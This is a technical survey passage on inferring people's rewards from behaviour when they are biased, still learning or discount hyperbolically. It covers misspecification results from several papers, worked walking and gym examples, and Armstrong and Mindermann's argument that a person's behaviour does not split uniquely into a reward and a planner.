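*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers the demonstrator's beliefs along with the reward. It describes a demonstrator by a reward function, a set of initial beliefs, a level of softmax noise and a way of discounting the future, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations make the observed actions likely. The discounting may be hyperbolic, meaning that the person divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Such a person can plan to eat at a vegetarian café but give in to a doughnut shop on the way.

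In one example, someone walks past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian café instead of taking a shorter route past a doughnut shop. The person may have been avoiding temptation, may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or may have wandered at random. The method assigns a probability to each explanation and shows how beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the person thought the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a great deal, but if they knew it was closed, their route gives no evidence about whether they like noodles.

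To compare the method with human judgement, Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk and another 31 to explain one that ended at a doughnut shop. In both cases, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest, and people preferred explanations based on false beliefs and simple preferences to those based on temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants also thought so. The participants' figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. A model without inconsistent discounting infers a preference for doughnuts.

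These experiments show that people explain behaviour by false beliefs and temptation as readily as the model does. The walker was fictional and had no real preferences to recover, so the experiments can't show whether these explanations are true. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

Neuroscientists have developed a related method for animals. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) assumes that an animal acts optimally given its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about how the world works, and infers those beliefs and the animal's rewards from its actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends this to continuous movements. It trains a family of artificial agents, each optimal under different assumptions about the task, then searches for the assumptions and rewards that best explain the observed behaviour.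 In a test on a simulated agent, the method recovered the correct assumptions and rewards.

Inverse rational control attributes mistakes to the animal's assumptions, whereas the standard model attributes them all to its actions. The risk is that errors in action will be misread as false beliefs, because with enough freedom in what an animal may believe, almost any behaviour is optimal for almost any reward. The test on a simulated agent does not address this risk, since that agent did act optimally on its assumptions. In a laboratory, the experimenter can at least change how the task works and see whether the animal's behaviour changes accordingly. An analyst who has only a log of past journeys cannot do this.

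### Demonstrators who are still learning

People correct some of their false beliefs over time. Suppose a walker new to a town thinks the long way is better and takes it three times in four for ten days, then discovers that the short way is better and takes that three times in four from then on. An analyst who pools all the days and assumes α = 1 infers a reward gap of 0 after 20 days, 0.85 after 100 and 1.07 after 1,000, approaching the true gap of 1.10.

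Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their learner chooses by a softmax over its current reward estimates, which approach the true rewards. The analyst estimates the rewards by counting how often the learner has taken each action, taking logarithms and dividing by a known β. If the learner's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of time, the bound on the analyst's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of time. The bound is loose when the learner rarely takes some action, because rare choices make the logarithm unreliable.

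The result is much weaker for a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action falls to zero. The analyst can then work out the best action by predicting that the learner will repeat its last one, but no method can guarantee to recover the rest of the reward. A learner who takes the same route from the first day might value only that route or might find all the routes equally good. Like the walker who takes the short way every day, this learner makes no mistakes from which the analyst could judge the size of the preference.

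Both results assume that the learner does learn. But the detouring driver never tries the main road, so never discovers that it is open, and the estimate for that road never improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that, oddly, the standard model requires a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person to know the exact value of every action and still choose at random.

### Beliefs and actions in a language model

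A person's beliefs are hard to measure separately from their choices. With a language model, researchers can try to read something like a belief from the network's internal activity. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in a small maze where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole maze as text at every step. The researchers trained classifiers, called probes, to decode the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also fitted a value for each state to the model's choices, using a softmax with β = 1.

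The researchers then split the expected loss from each action into two parts. The first, the belief–action gap, is how much worse the action is than the best one available given the decoded belief. The second is how much the model could gain by knowing the true state before choosing. They compared the actions the model took after writing out its reasoning with those it chose when they made it answer immediately. The table shows averages over 3,194 decisions, in units of the fitted values.

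| | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its decoded beliefs, though those beliefs became less precise. The probes identified the model's exact position in 34.8 per cent of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures arise in the step from information to action. In the card experiments, most human errors arose in the inference, but the cards were ambiguous, whereas the maze was in full view.

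The size of the gap depends heavily on the fitted values, which predict actions poorly. They predicted 29.2 per cent of held-out actions for immediate answers and 45.2 per cent after reasoning, where guessing among four options would get 25 per cent. The fit also assumed that the model's beliefs about its state were correct whenever it acted. If it acted on a wrong belief, the fitted values would reflect the mistake, just as the standard model turned the driver's false belief into a liking for the detour.

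The researchers also asked the model directly about the maze, which does not rely on the fitted values. As the model reasoned, its preferred action changed 682 times in the decisions examined, but in only 14 of those cases did its answers about the current state change in correctness. In 161 of the changes, it switched from a good action to a bad one, and in 66 of these all six of its answers were still right. In three other cases the researchers describe, the model walked into a wall although it answered correctly that the way was blocked. These look like errors in the action, but the questions were asked in separate runs, so a correct answer shows only that the model could work out where the wall was, not that it used this information when it chose to move.

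## How a wrong model of human error distorts the inferred reward

Every exponentiated-return model is wrong about people to some degree, so an analyst needs to know whether a nearly correct model of human error gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) formalize this question in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The demonstrator's policy comes from applying a behavioural model g, a rule that turns a reward into a policy, to the true reward. The analyst assumes a different model, f, and looks for a reward that would produce the observed policy under f. Leaving aside some technical conditions, f is robust to g if every reward the analyst could infer this way is close enough to the true one. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any error comes from the model.

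Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether an inferred reward is close enough to the true one. Under the weaker standard, the two rewards must have the same optimal policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann-rational model easily meets the weaker standard. It does so exactly when, in each state, the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose a walker has three routes home, worth 0, −1 and −10, and takes the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. At α = 1, the analyst infers that both of the worse routes are 1.10 below the best. An app using these inferred rewards will correctly recommend the best route, but it will treat the other two as equal if it has to choose between them.

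Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust only to a wrong value of β. The demonstrator must still be Boltzmann-rational, with the same β in every state. The causal-entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong value of α. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification under either standard.

Even confusing one softmax model with the other can lead an analyst to infer the wrong reward. In the earlier example of three paths, paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and path 3 is separate. Suppose path 3 is better than each of the others by 0.5 and α = 1. Travellers who follow the causal-entropy model take the shared stretch 55 per cent of the time, because it leads to two paths. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the shared stretch is better by 0.19, and so misidentifies the best path.

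### A wrong temperature and a wrong discount factor

A wrong temperature does little harm by these standards because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. It did more harm in the calibration experiments, where the learners could not rescale the reward freely. Even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can do far more damage.

Suppose a walker can go home directly or through a park, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9. If we add 90 to the reward for entering the park and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later, the two changes cancel under that assumption, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. The analyst therefore can't tell whether the true reward includes them. But if the walker's discount factor is really 0.95, the changes add up to 90 − 95 = −5. Changes ten times as large add up to −50, and reversing their signs gives +50. A reward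 that fits the walker's behaviour perfectly can therefore make the park route look arbitrarily good or bad.

Cao and colleagues' formula for the causal-entropy model shows where this error comes from. Every reward that fits the policy includes v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where γ is the assumed discount factor and v can be any function of the state. If the true discount factor is γ′, the reward equals a correct one plus an error of

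(γ′ − γ) · E[v(s′)].

A small mistake in γ causes only a small error in the inferred reward if v is small, but the observed behaviour does not bound v. Assuming the wrong dynamics adds a similar error term, equal to γ times the difference between the true and assumed averages of v(s′).

To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards that ignores differences in scale and any others that don't change the ranking of policies. It runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rewards, and it bounds the loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. Skalse and Abate prove that with a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

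These theorems describe the worst reward that fits the data, which need not be the one an algorithm returns. An algorithm that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to add 90 for entering a park and subtract 100 for leaving it. When the reward has fewer free parameters, the error can be modest. Suppose someone is indifferent between a café here, worth 1, and a better one five steps away. The better café is worth 1.29 if the discount factor is 0.95 and 1.69 if it is 0.9. If the true factor is 0.95, an analyst who assumes 0.9 overstates the better café's value by 31 per cent but still ranks it above the nearer one.

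Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward, whichever continuous model the analyst uses. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero. A walker who takes the short way 50.2 per cent of the time prefers it by 0.008 at α = 1, and one who takes it 49.8 per cent of the time prefers the long way by the same amount. Because the distance between rewards ignores scale, these two walkers' rewards count as exact opposites. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards this small are unlikely, and suggest excluding them.

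### People who discount hyperbolically

All the standard models assume exponential discounting, with one fixed discount factor. Psychological experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

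The outcome depends on how people deal with their own changes of mind. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naive" person buys the membership expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each type.

They then assume that the analyst knows which version is correct, along with the discount function and the temperature. Even so, in almost any environment of limited length, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. So even with a correct model of how someone discounts, a machine cannot work out from their behaviour what they would choose if they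 discounted consistently.

Skalse and Abate leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to future work, but we can work it out for the gym example. With α = 1, the naive person buys a membership 73 per cent of the time, and after buying it exercises 27 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with no discounting can match both figures exactly, but only with a reward of +1 for buying the membership and −1 for exercising and enjoying the benefits. The true rewards are −1 and +14. Because both inferred signs are wrong, a machine that acted on the inferred reward would renew the membership every year and advise the person against exercising.

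### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can in the worst case be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the analyst to a badly wrong reward. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The person is almost exactly Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is near 0 they hugely overvalue a tiny interval around one number. Because the interval is so narrow, their overall choice probabilities barely differ from the model's. But if that number is 1 and is the only recorded choice, the analyst infers that θ is near 1, even when it is near 0.

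Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived, since the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. Under an extra condition, they prove that

(error in the reward parameters)² ≤ (2/c) · KL.

Here KL is the divergence of the assumed model from the demonstrator's real policy, calculated at the true reward and averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The condition is that each action's log-probability curves downwards by at least c everywhere as a function of the reward parameters, so an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises cannot become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze where this condition fails because going up is the best move if a reward is low or high, but not if it is in between.

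The proof is short if we assume unlimited data. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under the assumed model. The analyst's estimate minimises L, so the curvature condition implies that L at the true parameters exceeds L at the estimate by at least c/2 times the squared error. This difference also equals the divergence at the true parameters minus the divergence at the estimate. Divergences are never negative, so the difference is at most the divergence at the true parameters, which gives the bound. This version of the proof needs the curvature condition to hold only for the assumed model, so the analyst can check it.

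The bound is weaker when c is small. For a choice between two options, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better one, so it is tiny for very consistent people. If the model predicts that a walker will take the short way 75 per cent of the time, and the real figure is 80, the analyst infers a reward gap of 1.39 instead of 1.10. If the model predicts 99 per cent and the real figure is 99.9, the analyst infers 6.91 instead of 4.60. The second error is eight times as large, although the divergence is about 0.007 in both cases.

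When two rewards produce identical behaviour, as in the park example, c is zero and the bound places no limit on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, so their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice. They also object to measuring error as the distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still favour opposite behaviour.

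For wrong dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the mistake multiplied by 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. In their grid-world tests, with five actions, a reward of 3 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is at least 75,000. A mistake of 0.001 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of 75, although the squared error in the reward could not exceed 4 in those tests. The bound is far too loose to be useful there, and the experiments are better evidence that the error in the reward stays in proportion to the mistake.

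In the grid worlds, simulated demonstrators could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer point worth less. They moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some underestimated how often this would happen, and others undervalued future rewards. As either bias grew, so did the divergence, and the error in the goal's inferred value grew smoothly with it.

Hong and colleagues also tested the result on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's position from the flights. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human model. They then started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and mixed in a growing share of the human policy. The estimate of the pad's position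 improved as that share grew, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the inferred reward.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The unknown reward was a single number, so the analyst could not mistake one motive for another. Each new model was also a blend of the old one and the correct one, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias may leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

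Errors also stayed small in the simulations in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the method assigned near-certainty to a wrong answer. It infers a person's attitude to risk by comparing a fixed list of candidates. In one test, the simulated person judged gambles by the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which was not on the list, and the method selected the average of the worst 10 per cent, which was. In another, the true attitude was a mixture of several measures that was also missing from the list, and the probability of a similar mixture converged to 1. An analyst could not tell from this probability alone that the true attitude was missing.

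### Biases that help, and learning them from data

A bias that the analyst understands can make a reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares a perfectly rational driver with a short-sighted one. The rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so the analyst learns nothing about that preference. The short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed, and otherwise stays in lane.

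Chan and colleagues tested whether a demonstrator's biases can help a learner infer the reward, using 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. They simulated each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, such as the transition probabilities or the discounting. They gave the learner the exact bias and scored its inference by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. With enough data, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one strength that gave a better score than perfect rationality. Strong optimism about outcomes gave the best score. Because Chan and colleagues picked the most helpful strength of each bias, the results show that biases can help, but not that people's actual biases do.

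Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour. With 64 equally likely rewards, a learner that ignores the behaviour has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16. A learner that is misled into giving the true reward a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.91. They also found evidence that a learner that knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

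An analyst who doesn't know the demonstrator's bias may be able to learn it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the way a demonstrator plans, then used it to infer rewards. The method needed either some tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Hong and colleagues summarise the result as showing that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that earlier methods for learning how people fall short of optimal behaviour assume a fixed policy, which someone still learning a task doesn't have.

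### Why behaviour does not split into a reward and a planner

Any algorithm that infers reward from behaviour needs prior knowledge. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all their biases, the "planner". The analyst sees only the resulting policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward. But any reward fits any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward, and observing the person in more environments doesn't help. Whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

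A planner that ignores the reward sounds absurd, and it is tempting to exclude it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They describe three pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that always produces the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
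- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs above takes only a few more instructions to describe than the policy does, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a reasonable explanation to be longer because it also has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes.

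Worse, reversing both the planner and the reward in any reasonable pair gives another pair of almost the same length that produces the same behavior. Someone who wants comfort and usually gets it behaves exactly like someone who wants discomfort and usually fails to get it. The argument depends on the programming language, since we could invent one that describes the reasonable pair in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that it holds for reasonable languages.

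The confounding of temperature and reward scale is a mild case of the same problem. A softmax with temperature α is a planner, and multiplying the temperature and the reward by the same number k gives another pair that fits equally well. All pairs with positive k rank the options the same way, but k = −1 fits equally well too, because (−R)/(−α) = R/α. A walker who prefers the short way by 1.10 and has a temperature of 1 behaves exactly like one who prefers the long way by 1.10 but tends to choose the worse route because their temperature is −1. Only the requirement that α be positive excludes the second walker, and observing more walks could not confirm that α is positive.

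Armstrong and Mindermann call such a requirement a normative assumption, meaning a claim about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot establish. They think inference is still possible, but it needs assumptions of this kind. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions, and a machine could use the same ones. Another idea is to treat biases as efficient solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is practical, and object that it equates human goals with evolution's.

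If we assume that people most often take the best action, Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that we can recover the best policy in the same environment. But even this fairly weak assumption fails for the gym member, who usually goes home although exercising has the higher total reward.

Calibration tasks are a more practical reply. If an experimenter supplies the reward, the person's behaviour reveals the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this approach by using tasks with known rewards to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward, without first modelling the person. Knowing the reward rules out the mirror image within those tasks. Outside them, the analyst must still assume, as with any calibration, that people pursue their own goals as they pursue supplied ones.

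Analysts can also ask people what they want, or note which choices they regret. Statements are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them too. To treat "I wish I had gone to the gym" as evidence about the reward, we must assume that people's statements usually reflect what they want. This assumes much less than a complete model of their biases does, and we make the same assumption in almost every conversation.

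### Why good predictions are not enough

Analysts usually check a model by how well it predicts behaviour held out from fitting. This tests the policy, but many different pairs of planner and reward give the same policy. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a model can therefore predict well and still misstate a person's values. One of their examples is a student who studies every night to do well in a test.

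Suppose the student studies nine nights in ten, so that at α = 1 a night of study is worth 2.20 more than a night off. The student might get that 2.20 from enjoying the studying itself, or might dislike it by 1 and expect each night to add 3.20 to the value of the result. Both explanations predict every evening before the test equally well, including evenings the analyst held back. If the test is cancelled, the first predicts that the student will still study nine nights in ten, and the second predicts only 27 per cent of nights.

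A model that predicts someone's behaviour better can give a worse account of their values. In the gym example, the analyst who assumed no discounting matched the true rates of 73 per cent for buying and 27 per cent for exercising, but got both signs wrong. A second analyst who knew the true rewards and the right form of discounting, but thought k was 0.9 instead of 1, would predict 78 per cent and 45 per cent. Someone choosing between the two models by predictive accuracy would pick the first.

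A new kind of choice would distinguish the two models. Suppose the gym offers a membership that commits the buyer to exercising, and the only alternative is to go home. The whole plan is worth 1 to the naive person at the start, so they should accept 73 per cent of the time. The first analyst's rewards of +1 and −1 cancel, so their model predicts 50 per cent. The second analyst's model predicts 78 per cent, which is much closer.
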